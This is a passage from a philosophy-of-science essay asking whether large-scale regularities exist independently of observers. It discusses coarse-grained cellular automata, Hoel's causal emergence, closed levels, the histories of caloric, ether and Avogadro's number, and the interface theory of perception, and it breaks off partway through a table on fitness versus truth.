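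Rickles, Elshatlawy and Arsiwalla (2023), in *Ruliology*, explain the model more formally. (Elshatlawy and Arsiwalla give Wolfram Research as an affiliation.) In one example, two rules replace A with BBB and BB with A. Starting from A, the first step gives BBB. The second can give either AB or BA, depending on which pair of Bs is replaced. Either can then become BBBB, so the two branches rejoin. An observer who cannot distinguish AB from BA will see a single history: A, then BBB, then a string of one A and one B, then BBBB.

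The branches follow from the rules, and the single history follows from the observer's limits, but the step to real physics is mostly asserted. Rickles and colleagues say only that continuous space and time "may potentially emerge" from such structures on a large scale. They treat quantum mechanics as a consequence of the branching, but branches that split and rejoin are not enough to produce interference. Two routes lead to BBBB, and nothing in the replacement rules allows them to cancel as the electron's routes do. For them to cancel, someone has to add amplitudes and justify them.

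Wolfram explains the second law by saying that limited observers cannot follow the molecules and so describe their motion as random. Robertson's argument about forwards compatibility counts against this, since averaging the exact motion just once already shows the rise in entropy. Wolfram's description of a pressure gauge relies on the piston's physical properties as well as the observer's limits. The piston adds up countless molecular impacts because the forces holding it together are much stronger than those from the gas.

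The two facts about observers are also not enough to pick out our laws. Conway's Game of Life is one of the computations in the ruliad. A creature built from its cells could have limited computing power and believe that it persists, yet its large-scale laws would concern gliders on a square grid, not curved space-time. Wolfram could reply that an observer's location in the ruliad matters too. Rickles and colleagues in effect require this, because they say physicists must use the ruliad to pinpoint the system of rules that matches our reality. But then the rules around the observer explain much of what Wolfram attributed to the observer.

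### What would count as a rival

Renaming the variables does not produce a rival set of laws. For a free particle of mass m, the position six seconds from now equals its present position plus 6p/m, where p is its momentum. A question about the future position is therefore the same as one about a particular combination of present position and momentum. Gell-Mann and Hartle show that many apparently different realms are the everyday one described in different variables. Slightly moving the boundaries of the volumes over which quantities are averaged doesn't produce a real rival either.

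A useful rival set of large-scale laws needs autonomous variables that we can specify without solving the Schrödinger equation for the whole universe. Determinism alone is not enough. Suppose we ask at every second whether the universe is in exactly the state that the equation implies. The answer is always yes, and the histories decohere perfectly, but we would have to solve the equation for the whole universe just to state the question.

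Gell-Mann and Hartle come closest to an example of other large-scale laws when they discuss Seth Lloyd's description of the universe as a quantum computer, in which the universe passes from one state to the next exactly deterministically at evenly spaced instants. They call this example "somewhat artificial". A true rival to the familiar laws would be what some science fiction writers call a goblin world, with its own approximate laws for quantities that are not local averages of familiar ones. Gell-Mann and Hartle think such worlds are possible and that creatures might evolve in them.

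Nobody has shown that our universe allows other large-scale laws. A convincing case would derive closed equations for a different set of variables from the basic quantum laws, as physicists derive the Navier–Stokes equations for the familiar ones. The lack of examples is weak evidence that none exist, because physicists have mostly tested variables they already used. A systematic search would need a way to score realms for simplicity and predictability. *A Measure of Classicality* (Hartle and Gell-Mann, 2021) proposes a measure from their earlier paper "Strong Decoherence". In 2008 Hartle judged that none of the approaches explored by then was fully satisfactory.

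Hartle suggests that contact with aliens might help if their senses registered different variables. People could learn about those variables only through their correlation with familiar ones, just as physicists learn a particle's spin from a laboratory pointer. Dowker and Kent add, however, that for three creatures in separate realms, there might be consistent probabilities for what each pair experiences but not for what all three experience.

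Additional laws that are compatible with ours are easy to find, as the flow equations and the thermodynamics of a single fluid show.

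## Simulated worlds whose basic laws are known

In a simulated world, the programmer chooses the basic law. If the world is small enough, a computer can try many ways of grouping its detailed states and check exactly which groupings obey laws of their own. Human perception plays no part in the check, although people still decide what kinds of grouping the computer tries. Physicists can't search our universe for every set of large-scale laws, because they don't know its basic law and couldn't solve it for everything at once if they did.

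### Blocks of cells

The simplest worlds of this kind are the elementary cellular automata that Wolfram studied in the 1980s. Each is a row of black or white cells that all update together at each time step. A cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can show eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

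The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to coarse-grain all 256. They gave a fuller account in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). They divided the row into blocks of N cells and used a many-to-one map P to replace each block with a single cell. The map succeeds if there is a rule B for the new cells such that, for every starting row x,

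P(Aᴺ(x)) = B(P(x)),

where Aᴺ stands for N ticks of the original rule. Running the detailed world for N ticks and then summarising it must give the same result as summarising it first and running the simpler world for one tick. Mathematicians say in this case that coarse-graining commutes with time evolution. It amounts to autonomy with no exceptions.

In rule 146, for example, a cell turns black if all three cells are black, or if the cell itself is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The resulting patterns look random. We can group the cells into blocks of three and count a block as black only if all its cells are. Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one tick earlier. Three ticks earlier, there must have been nine, which make up three black blocks. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours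 were black. Large black regions shrink steadily from the edges, which we can predict without following the random-looking detail.

### What the search found

There are 2^(2^N) − 2 ways to colour blocks of N cells black or white, leaving out the two that give every block the same colour. That makes 14 for blocks of two, 65,534 for blocks of four and over four billion for blocks of five. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all of them up to blocks of four. Their second method starts by merging two block patterns and merges others only where the rule forces it. With both methods, they found maps for 240 of the 256 rules. They found none for rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 or the versions of these with left and right or black and white exchanged. They suspect that more computing power would have helped.

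Some successful maps use variables that people would have thought of. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which a black cell is a car that moves one place to the right if that place is empty. The number of cars in each block obeys its own rule for blocks of two, but not for blocks of four, because the cars' positions also matter. If the road ahead is clear, two cars at the front of a block of four will both be in the next block after four ticks, but if they start at the back, only one will. For blocks of four, the search found a grouping with six states, although there are only five possible numbers of cars.

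Other maps are less obvious. Under rule 105, a cell turns black if an even number of the three cells are black. If we count a pair as black whenever its two cells match, the pairs follow rule 150, under which a cell turns black if an odd number of the three are black. This map groups two black cells with two white ones, whereas averaging would put them at opposite extremes.

The most surprising success was rule 110. People can build a universal computer from this automaton's moving patterns, so it is computationally irreducible. This means roughly that nobody can predict its state after a million ticks with much less work than running it that long. But under rule 110 the sequence white, black, white, black, white can appear only in the starting row. If we colour that block black and every other block white, the simplified world turns entirely white after one tick and stays white. This large-scale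 law is exact but almost trivial. Other maps keep far more information but simplify little. For blocks of six, the search reduced 64 patterns to 63, and for blocks of twelve it removed 1,131 of 4,096, or 28%.

So the total of 240 does not mean that 240 automata have useful large-scale laws. But there are better examples than rule 110. Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed a universal automaton whose cells have 14 possible states, and left part of its rule unspecified. If the missing entries leave cells unchanged, pairs of cells fall into four groups that never change. The groups track three kinds of lasting structure in an otherwise unpredictable world.

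Israeli and Goldenfeld also asked why maps were so easy to find. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary rules have a map. Among randomly chosen rules for cells with four states, only about one in 16 million does. A pair of black or white cells also has four states, but the rule for pairs is far from random, since all 64 entries in its table follow from the eight entries of the original rule. As blocks get bigger, the table grows without containing any new information. Numerical tests suggested that nearly every automaton has a map at a large enough scale. Many of these tests counted empty maps like the one for rule 110. But when the tests required half the block states to be black and half white, maps also became more common as rules became simpler.

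They ask whether a large-scale description is subjective or dictated by the system, and conclude that "it is both". The rule determines which maps work, and people choose among those. This is the selection answer, and in a simulated world we can check it exactly.

However, the search's own method limited which regularities it could find. It considered only neighbouring cells in blocks of equal size, so it could not pick out the moving patterns in rule 110 as objects. It also required the law to hold without exception, which would rule out the gas laws.

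### Whether the large scale can beat the small scale

A grouping that obeys its own law might still be no better than the detailed description. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that it sometimes is better, because its causal relationships are stronger. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures this strength by effective information. An experimenter sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and records what follows. Effective information is the number of bits that the chosen state gives about the next one:

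EI = H(next state) − H(next state | chosen state),

where H is uncertainty in bits.

Suppose a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves at random to one of those same three, and from state 4 it never moves. If an experimenter starts it in each state equally often, all four states are equally likely to come next, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the starting state reduces this to zero for state 4 and to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits for each of the others, an average of 1.19 bits. The effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. If states 1 to 3 are treated as a single state, each of the two remaining states always leads to itself, and starting in each equally often gives 1 bit of effective information. Hoel calls this gain causal emergence. With 999 interchangeable states instead of three, the detailed description would have only 0.011 bits and the grouped one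 would still have 1 bit.

But the two calculations describe different experiments. To choose the group half the time, the experimenter must choose states 1, 2 and 3 one-sixth of the time each, and state 4 half the time. With those weights, the uncertainty about the next detailed state is 1.79 bits, of which 0.79 remain once the chosen state is known, so the detailed description also scores 1 bit. If the experimenter instead chooses all four states equally often in both calculations, the group comes up three-quarters of the time, and both descriptions score 0.81 bits. In general, grouping can never increase the information when the weights match, because it only removes distinctions.

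Hoel knew that grouping changes the weights and regarded this as the source of the gain. He compared it with Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which the capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry with the best choice of inputs. But capacity is a property of the channel, and an experimenter can reach the example's capacity of 1 bit without grouping any states, by choosing state 4 half the time. Hoel also replied that the weights may come from nature rather than from an experimenter. In that case, both descriptions again score the same.

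Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, accepts that the theory should not depend on equal weights. His new score combines determinism, which measures how predictable effects are, with specificity, which measures how much the effects of different states differ. One version of it equals the old information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. For the four-state system, this gives:

| How often states 1, 2, 3 and 4 are chosen | Information, detailed | Information, grouped | New score, detailed | New score, grouped |
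|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.50 | 1 |

The revision meets the objection as stated, because the gain now remains when the weights are matched, as Hoel says. But it does so by changing what counts as a gain. The detailed description scores lower because it does not predict which of three random states comes next, a prediction the grouped description doesn't have to make. Someone who knows the exact state can still predict the next group perfectly.

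Hoel still recommends equal weights at every scale. Otherwise, he argues, anyone studying a light switch would have to weight its positions by the number of atoms involved. That is a good reason to give "on" and "off" equal weight, but it doesn't justify using different weights when comparing the switch with its atoms.

Under the new theory, there is no causal emergence if every detailed state leads with certainty to a different successor. The exact laws of classical mechanics work this way, so Laplace's demon would find no causal emergence in a gas. Hoel replies that only a model of the entire universe could be this certain, and that such a model would contain no causes because nothing outside it could intervene. This reply may justify using the theory in practical science, but it makes the advantage of the large scale depend on what the model leaves out.

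In the example, knowing which of the two groups the system is in predicts the next group as well as knowing which of the four states it is in. This supports the view that high-level regularities are discovered, and it does so without assuming that the large scale is superior.

### Closed levels

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, study when a large-scale description is complete in this sense. They compare it with software. A command to add two numbers gives the same result whatever the individual electrons in the computer are doing. They define three kinds of closure:

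- **Informational closure.** The detailed history adds nothing to the large-scale history for predicting the large-scale future. This is an exact version of Robertson's condition that the temperature screens off the molecular motions.
- **Causal closure.** Every detailed difference that matters to the large-scale future is also visible in the large-scale history.
- **Computational closure.** The causal states of the large-scale description, meaning its groups of histories with the same predicted future, are themselves groupings of the causal states of the detailed one. Scientists can then get the large-scale theory by simplifying the detailed theory.

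Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always occur together. For groupings of a system's present states, they also guarantee computational closure, but the reverse is not true. Despite the word "causal", the result covers interventions only if the detailed description leaves nothing out.

One of their examples is Ehrenfest's model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, the computer picks a molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. If q is one half and 30 of 40 molecules are on the left, the number on the left falls with probability 37.5% and rises with probability 12.5%. These probabilities are the same whichever 30 molecules are on the left, so the number on the left is a closed variable.

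One world can have several closed levels. For example, suppose a walker moves at random around a network made of two clusters of 10 points and three clusters of 20, with strong links inside each cluster and uniformly weak links between clusters. The walker's current cluster is a closed variable, and so is the size of that cluster, which is a coarser description.

Closed variables can also be very hard to see. Under rule 150, with the ends of the row joined in a ring, each black cell counts towards three cells at the next tick. Since three is odd, the number of black cells always stays odd or always stays even. This law has no exceptions, but nobody would notice it by watching the cells, because changing one cell in a thousand switches the total between odd and even.

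Closure, like autonomy, is not enough on its own. Even pure noise is closed, since no detail helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues deal with this by comparing causal states. Noise and a constant each have only one causal state, so both count as trivial. Two exact copies of a process count as one level. This method is better than counting every commuting map, but it still leaves a hierarchy of levels and doesn't determine which matters most.

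The neuroscience example is less impressive than it sounds, because the modeller built the large-scale variables into it. In a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, five numbers can be enough to predict the behaviour of 1,000 artificial neurons as accurately as possible. Each number measures how closely the present activity resembles one of five stored patterns, and the modeller uses those same patterns to set the strengths of the connections. Applying the theory to large real systems is difficult because it requires estimating their causal states from data.

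### Which comparison counts as emergence

*Emergence* (2025), a review of the subject, questions how these closures relate to novelty, which many people take to be the essence of emergence. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, avoid defining emergence by novelty, because whether something is surprising depends on who is looking. Most of their types require instead a map that commutes with time evolution, at least approximately, and differ in what the map is like:

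| Type | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | A commuting map, with no division into parts | Classical mechanics from quantum mechanics |
| 1a, direct | Large parts made of particular small parts, by a simple map | The Earth's centre of mass |
| 1b, incompressible | The same, but by a map with no short description | A glider in the Game of Life |
| 2, nonlocal | Large-scale variables spread over many distant parts | A treaty between countries |
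| 3, augmented | Extra variables that the small parts do not determine | Some theories of consciousness |

The length of the map is a more objective standard than surprise, but the glider is a strange example of an incompressible map, because it takes only five cells to describe and the same short list of shapes identifies gliders on a grid of any size. The whole-row law of rule 150 shows that a nonlocal variable can also have a very short description. Carroll and Parola see no reason in current physics to expect the augmented type of emergence, in which the large scale would change how particles behave.

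Carroll and Parola regard useful large-scale laws as special rather than typical, since throwing away information usually ruins predictions. Israeli and Goldenfeld's 240 successes seem to contradict this, but much of the conflict disappears because some of their maps preserve so little information. Carroll and Parola do not try to say when useful patterns exist.

In November 2026, Liu and Zhang's *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* proposed a more general framework based on category theory, the mathematics of objects and the arrows between them. The objects might be states and the arrows transitions, and a coarse-graining must preserve how arrows combine. The coarse-graining counts as emergence if it belongs to a class that researchers have agreed to allow, does more than rename things, and improves a property they chose in advance. The last condition can rule out trivial cases,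 such as merging every state into one.

The property need not involve change over time. Liu and Zhang reduce two networks of 450 points to nine communities each. Three measures of how well the points are connected improve in one network and worsen in the other, so the improvement doesn't come from having fewer points.

In Liu and Zhang's framework, the disagreement over Hoel's example is about which property to choose. Grouping the three states counts as emergence if the property is Hoel's new score, but not if it is information with matched weights. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that emergence therefore depends on the observer, and that even after choosing a property there may be more than one best coarse-graining. They leave the choice of property to each field of science. Their framework can therefore organise claims that one level is privileged, but it can't show that any level is privileged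 in the world itself.

### From simulated worlds to ours

Arithmetic determines whether a map commutes with a known rule. Black blocks in rule 146 shrink according to rule 128 whether or not anybody is watching, and a mind that could follow every cell would find the same thing. The strongest form of the limits answer is therefore false for these worlds. In the searches, people also used algebra and computation to discover exact laws that a human spectator would overlook, such as those about matching pairs and odd totals. People can easily understand these laws, so they show that perception misses regularities, but not that some regularities are beyond human thought.

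Drawing conclusions about our own universe is harder. Most automata are irreversible, because different rows can lead to the same next row. Detail therefore disappears even without coarse-graining, and the empty law for rule 110 depends on this loss. Classical mechanics never erases detail this way. Ehrenfest's model avoids the problem by making the molecules jump at random, but for a real gas physicists have to derive such jumps from the exact motion, using assumptions like Zwanzig's.

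A more relevant simulation would have a reversible basic law and many interacting particles. Its programmers would search for approximate laws among variables nobody had suggested. If they kept finding density, momentum and energy, that would be good evidence that physicists had not merely overlooked the alternatives. If they found other variables whose present values predicted their future values equally well, that would give the selection answer the kind of example nobody has yet found in quantum mechanics.

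## The record of science

Unlike the basic law of a simulated world, which never changes, physicists' accounts of heat, light and matter have changed several times, while engineers and opticians kept using many of the same large-scale regularities. If those regularities depended on the ideas and instruments of the people who found them, they should tend to disappear when later scientists replace those ideas and instruments.

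### Success and its explanation

Philosophers have mostly used this history to argue about scientific realism, the view that successful theories are approximately true and that the things they postulate exist. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". On this view, if there were no atoms, it would be a coincidence that calculations about atoms so often give correct results. Robertson uses the same form of argument in complaining that the limits answer makes the high-level sciences look lucky.

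Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, replied by listing twelve once-successful theories that scientists had since abandoned. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, caloric (heat as a fluid) and the ether (the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled). Laudan guessed that for every successful theory whose central terms still seem to refer to something real, one could find half a dozen whose terms do not. If that guess is right, a theory's success is poor evidence that it is true.

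That ratio is only a guess. A student essay in Philsoc (2021) reports two attempts to check whether the list is representative. Fahrbach argued that all the theory changes on it happened during the first 5% of the scientific work ever done. Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a collection of past ones and found that scientists still accept 29, have abandoned 6 and are still debating 5. At Laudan's ratio, about 34 of the 40 should have been abandoned. But a random draw helps only if the collection is representative, and people may be more likely to remember and collect the theories that survived.

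In *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, Psillos shortens the list by counting only theories from mature sciences that predicted something their inventors had not built into them. Newton's theory, for example, predicted the tides, which he had not used to construct it. This test excludes the humours and the crystalline spheres, but Psillos admits that caloric and the ether remain.

Most of the entries on Laudan's list are hidden substances or mechanisms meant to explain what people observed. Scientists usually kept the observed regularities when they gave up these explanations. Humoral medicine is one exception, because it also sorted patients into large-scale kinds, such as the phlegmatic and the choleric, that doctors no longer use.

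### Carnot's theorem without caloric

The French engineer Sadi Carnot, in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824), asked how much work an engine can get from heat. He assumed that heat is a fluid, caloric, which falls from a hot body to a cold one without loss, as water falls through a mill. His main result was that the most work obtainable from a given amount of heat depends on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine uses steam, air or another substance.

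Suppose the best reversible steam engine gets 250 joules of work from 1,000 joules of heat, and a rival engine gets 300. We can use 250 of the rival's joules to run the first engine backwards. On the caloric theory, this returns all the heat to the boiler and leaves 50 joules of work from nothing. Carnot rejected this as perpetual motion.

By 1850 James Joule's experiments had made it very likely that engines use up heat when they do work. If so, the steam engine passes only 750 joules to the cold side and the rival only 700. When we run the steam engine backwards, it takes 750 joules out of the cold side, so the extra 50 joules come from there and Carnot's argument fails. (Erlichson (1999), in *Sadi Carnot, 'Founder of the Second Law of Thermodynamics'*, holds that the proof works on either theory of heat, but I think this step does not.)

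Clausius, in *On the Moving Force of Heat*, therefore gave the theorem a new basis. If the rival does only 250 joules of work, it needs 833 joules from the boiler. Running the steam engine backwards with that work puts 1,000 joules into the boiler. Together, the two engines move 167 joules from cold to hot without using any work, and Clausius pointed out that heat does not behave like that. He concluded that the new theory conflicted only with Carnot's addition that "no heat is lost", so he could keep the regularity without the theory behind it or its original proof.

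Another part of the caloric theory did not survive. Its supporters assumed that a gas at a given temperature and volume contains a definite total amount of heat. Clausius showed that the heat needed to bring a gas to a new state depends on the route. For example, a mole of helium that goes from 300 to 400 kelvin and doubles its volume takes about 3,550 joules if we warm it first and then let it push a piston out slowly, but only about 2,980 if it expands first. Its energy rises by about 1,250 joules either way. Total heat was a high-level variable that did not exist, so a regularity's being high-level does not guarantee that it will survive.

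Philosophers still disagree about what the case shows. According to Psillos, later theories tend to keep the parts of a theory that produced its successes. Chang (2002), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, replies that beliefs about caloric as a material substance were central to caloric theory's successes. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that we can settle the matter by using ordinary historical standards to compare rival accounts of what Joseph Black and Antoine Lavoisier said about whether heat is material. This dispute matters more for realism than for high-level regularities, since Carnot's limit holds whether or not he needed the idea of caloric to find it.

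Chang's more serious objection here is that we can't infer truth from preservation. Scientists might keep old results for convenience. Stemeroff (2022) quotes the worry that retaining structure is merely "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". Convenience is unlikely to explain the survival of Carnot's limit, because engineers have had a strong commercial reason to beat it for two centuries and none has.

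### Fresnel's equations without the ether

In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a transparent surface reflects. He thought of light as a sideways vibration in an elastic ether. If light arrives at an angle i from the perpendicular and continues through the glass at an angle r, the reflected fractions for its two directions of polarisation are

R₁ = [sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)]² and R₂ = [tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)]².

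For ordinary glass at i = 56.3°, the two angles add up to 90°, so R₂ is zero and R₁ is about 15%. The reflected light is then completely polarised, which anyone can check with a polarising filter.

James Clerk Maxwell later described light as a vibration of electric and magnetic fields. Physicists derived Fresnel's equations from Maxwell's theory and eventually dropped the ether too. In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall concluded that Fresnel had been wrong about what vibrates but right about the structure of the vibrations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* presents this position as an attempt to take both the no-miracles argument and Laudan's history seriously.

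If structure means only the form of an equation, the survival of structure shows very little. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that, given enough objects, we can define relations among them with any structure we like. (Putnam used similar freedom to argue that a rock runs any program.) The same equation can also describe unrelated things. For example, the equation for the spread of heat also describes the prices of some stock options. More than the form of Fresnel's equations has survived, because they still relate the same measurable quantities, angles and brightness, as when he wrote them.

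Saatsi (2005) suggests that realists should believe in the multiply realised properties that made a theory successful. On this reading, Fresnel needed a sideways vibration that behaved the right way at the surface of the glass, and it didn't matter what was vibrating. This resembles Fodor's account of money, except that coins and cheques both exist, whereas one of the two supposed bases for light never did.

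Fresnel's equations are also high-level in a more ordinary sense. A cube of glass one wavelength of visible light across contains several billion atoms, and the equations represent their combined response with a single number, the refractive index. X-rays, whose wavelengths are close to the spacing between atoms, produce diffraction patterns in crystals that these equations do not describe. So a high-level regularity with a limited range survived in this case, not only some mathematics.

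### Thirteen ways to count molecules

Scientists can also test a regularity or an object by measuring it in several unrelated ways, which philosophers call triangulation. The best-known example is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole. In *Atoms*, the French physicist Jean Perrin (1916) collected thirteen measurements of it.

Two of Perrin's methods for measuring Avogadro's number used grains of gamboge, a tree resin, suspended in water. In the first, he counted the grains at different heights. If grains obey the same laws as gas molecules, they should thin out with height as the atmosphere does, but much faster because they are heavier. The concentration of grains with a radius of 0.2 micrometres halves every few hundredths of a millimetre, while the density of air halves about every five and a half kilometres. By 1909 this method had given a value of 7.05 × 10²³.

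The second method followed the random jiggling of single grains, known as Brownian motion. Albert Einstein had predicted that the average squared displacement along one direction in time t would be

(RT / N) × t / (3πaη),

where R is the gas constant, T is the temperature, N is Avogadro's number, a is the radius of the grain and η is the viscosity of the liquid. Perrin's student Chaudesaigues found that this average grew from 45 to 195 square micrometres when the interval went from 30 to 120 seconds, close to the predicted fourfold increase. About 3,000 displacements gave a value of 7.15 × 10²³. The Einstein Papers' *Brownian Motion* notes that earlier measurements by Victor Henri had gone against the theory. Many French physicists had already decided that Einstein's formula was wrong or incomplete, so they were not expecting agreement.

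Other methods did not use grains. According to the Einstein Papers' *Dissertation on Molecular Dimensions*, Einstein obtained 6.56 × 10²³ for Avogadro's number from the viscosity of sugar solutions. Perrin also listed values from the blue of the sky, the spectrum of hot bodies and the helium that radium gives off. All thirteen values lay between 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³. If each method had been equally likely to give any value within a factor of ten, the chance of such close agreement would have been about one in a hundred billion. Henri Poincaré, who had resisted the idea of atoms, accepted it because of what he called "multiple correspondences between results obtained by totally different processes".

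The methods were probably not as independent as this calculation assumes. Eleven of the thirteen values are higher than the modern one, 6.02 × 10²³, which suggests that the errors had some common influence. Perhaps the experimenters knew roughly what number to expect.

These results established the existence of molecules, which are low-level relative to a gas, but they also extended a high-level regularity, the gas laws. The height method works because grains about a billion times heavier than an air molecule still obey those laws.

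Ladyman concludes that real objects show up in different kinds of measurement and at different scales. To explain rocks and fossils, geologists first proposed that continents move, but they accepted tectonic plates only after magnetic measurements of the ocean floor also indicated movement. Ladyman thinks that hurricanes, people and social structures are as well supported as the objects of physics if they pass the same test, but they may not all pass. For example, economists can calculate national income by adding up what people produce, what they earn or what they spend, but these totals are equal by definition, so comparing them mainly checks the bookkeeping.

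Wimsatt calls a regularity robust if people can detect it in several independent ways. He developed this idea for investigators with limited abilities who make mistakes. If each step in a chain of reasoning is 95% reliable and errors are independent, a chain of twenty steps is sound only 36% of the time. Such investigators therefore do better with several short, independent arguments, which rarely all fail together, than with one long one. Robustness is thus a test designed for finite minds, but the regularities that pass it need not depend on those minds. However, a real regularity that people could detect by only one method would fail the test.

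### Alternatives nobody thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted their evidence just as well. Darwin supposed that children resemble their parents because every part of a parent's body sends particles to the reproductive organs. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that the resemblance might arise because parent and child both grew from the same stock of hereditary material, as his cousin Francis Galton soon proposed. If failures like this are common, scientists may agree partly because they have all missed the same alternatives. The physicists in Perrin's table had similar training, and they assumed in all thirteen calculations that there were molecules to count.

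Stanford (2003) also argues that realists such as Psillos win only Pyrrhic victories. They credit a past theory's success to the parts that survived, but they use today's theories to decide both which parts produced the success and which parts were true, so the two lists are bound to match. Scientists at the time could not easily have made the same division. Maxwell, for example, was sure that a material ether filled the space between the stars.

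This is a strong objection to realism about hidden mechanisms, but Clausius is a partial counterexample. He separated Carnot's principle from caloric in 1850, before anyone knew the outcome, partly because experience agreed surprisingly well with the principle. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had thought that abandoning Carnot's assumptions would cause "innumerable" difficulties.

Stanford's argument is also a weak objection to the claim that high-level regularities exist, since scientists can measure how much light a window reflects without first imagining every alternative to the ether. It is a stronger objection to the claim that our regularities are privileged, or that our list of them is complete, because people with different ideas might have built their sciences around other variables.

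Michela Massimi accepts much of this history without concluding that scientists invent what they study. In *Perspectival Realism* (2022) she argues that people identify phenomena from within a perspective, meaning the knowledge, instruments and methods of a particular community at a particular time. On her account, a phenomenon is something stable that people can infer from several perspectives. One of her examples is electric charge. Around 1900 J. J. Thomson and Max Planck both estimated its basic unit, though they had quite different ideas about what they were studying. Thomson used clouds of charged droplets, while Planck calculated it from the spectrum of hot bodies and got within about 3% of the modern value.

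Massimi's view is close to the selection answer, with historical communities in place of species. It depends on how different the perspectives are, but Thomson and Planck shared a great deal of physics.

### What the record leaves out

Ladyman says that special sciences are possible only to the extent that the data in their domain can be compressed. The history of science is therefore mostly a history of the places where compression worked, which makes it a poor guide to how much of the world has high-level regularities. For example, seismologists know that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude, but they have searched without success for reliable warning signs of particular earthquakes. Textbooks give the first result much more space than the second. Someone who judged from textbooks would think that the large-scale world was more orderly than it is, much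 as Eddington's ichthyologist misjudged the sea.

Bas van Fraassen answered the no-miracles argument by saying that the success of current theories is no surprise, because scientists discard the unsuccessful ones. This selection explains why surviving theories fit past tests, but not why they pass new ones. If a million people guess the results of twenty coin tosses, about one will get them all right, and that person will probably get only about half of the next twenty. Carnot's limit, by contrast, was based on steam and air but later held for petrol engines and power stations.

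Some regularities have disappeared as instruments improved. Around 1900 several astronomers drew networks of straight canals on Mars. In 1903 Edward Maunder and J. E. Evans asked schoolboys to copy a disc covered in irregular marks from various distances, and some of them drew straight lines that were not on it. Larger telescopes later showed irregular patches where the astronomers had drawn canals. The limits answer is correct about the canals, and Maunder and Evans showed how observers produced them, which is what Broad asked for.

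More often, instruments have shown that a regularity is only approximate. If the gas law were exact, the pressure of air heated at constant volume and the volume of air heated at constant pressure would rise by the same fraction per degree. Clausius reports measurements of 0.003665 for the first and 0.003670 for the second, a difference of about 0.14%. The law remains a very good approximation for gases far from the point at which they condense.

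Scientists have also used instruments to find kinds that nobody had suspected. Ladyman mentions the archaea, which look much like bacteria under a microscope. Carl Woese and George Fox separated the two groups in 1977 by comparing their RNA, and biologists now regard this division as one of the deepest in the living world. Biologists had missed it by eye, but they could understand it once they had the sequences.

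## Human perception and everyday classification

Before biologists had RNA sequences, they relied on their eyes to classify organisms. Natural selection shaped human eyes, and it favours whatever helps an animal leave offspring, whether or not it shows the animal its surroundings accurately. Everyday categories such as "water", "door" and "bird" may therefore reflect human needs more than the structure of the world.

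### The interface theory

In *The interface theory of perception* (2015), Hoffman, Singh and Prakash compare perception to a computer desktop. Two files in the same folder may be stored in different places on the disk, and a desktop that showed their actual locations would be harder to use. They argue that natural selection has given each species its own set of useful icons. For humans, these include physical objects and even space and time. The theory therefore casts doubt on low-level descriptions as well as high-level ones, since a particle with a position is also an object in space.

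In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), Martínez discusses one of Hoffman's examples. Males of an Australian jewel beetle try to mate with brown beer bottles, which have much the same colour and shine as the females. Looking for something shiny and brown worked well enough as a way to find mates until people left bottles lying around.

The main argument concerns things that are best in moderation, such as water, since an animal can die of thirst or drown. In Martínez's version of the model, amounts run from 0 to 1, and the payoff follows a bell curve that peaks at 0.5 and has a standard deviation of 0.15. A creature faces three amounts, sees each as one of four colours, and always picks the highest-ranked colour.

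If higher-ranked colours have to stand for larger amounts, a creature with even the best set of colours earns an average payoff of only 0.48. It prefers an amount of 1, which is worth almost nothing, to an amount of 0.3, which is worth 0.41. If the colours follow the payoff instead, so that amounts of 0.3 and 0.7 look alike, the average payoff is 0.67. Creatures whose colours follow the payoff would leave more offspring and eventually replace the others.

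The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* objects that such models confuse perception with behaviour. This is right, because the creature that sees amounts loses mainly because it has to want as much as possible. If it sees amounts only as low, medium (0.315 to 0.685) or high, but can choose medium first, it earns about 0.63 on average, with one colour fewer. The remaining gap shrinks as the creature gains more colours.

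### Fitness beats truth

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, make a more general argument by comparing two strategies for creatures with the same senses. A "truth" creature works out which state of the world most probably caused each sensation, then chooses the sensation whose most probable cause has the highest payoff. A "fitness-only" creature averages the payoff over all possible causes of each sensation, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the sensation with the highest average.

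Their example has three foods and two possible sensations, A and B:

| Food | Share of all food | Chance of causing A | Chance of causing B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| 2 | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

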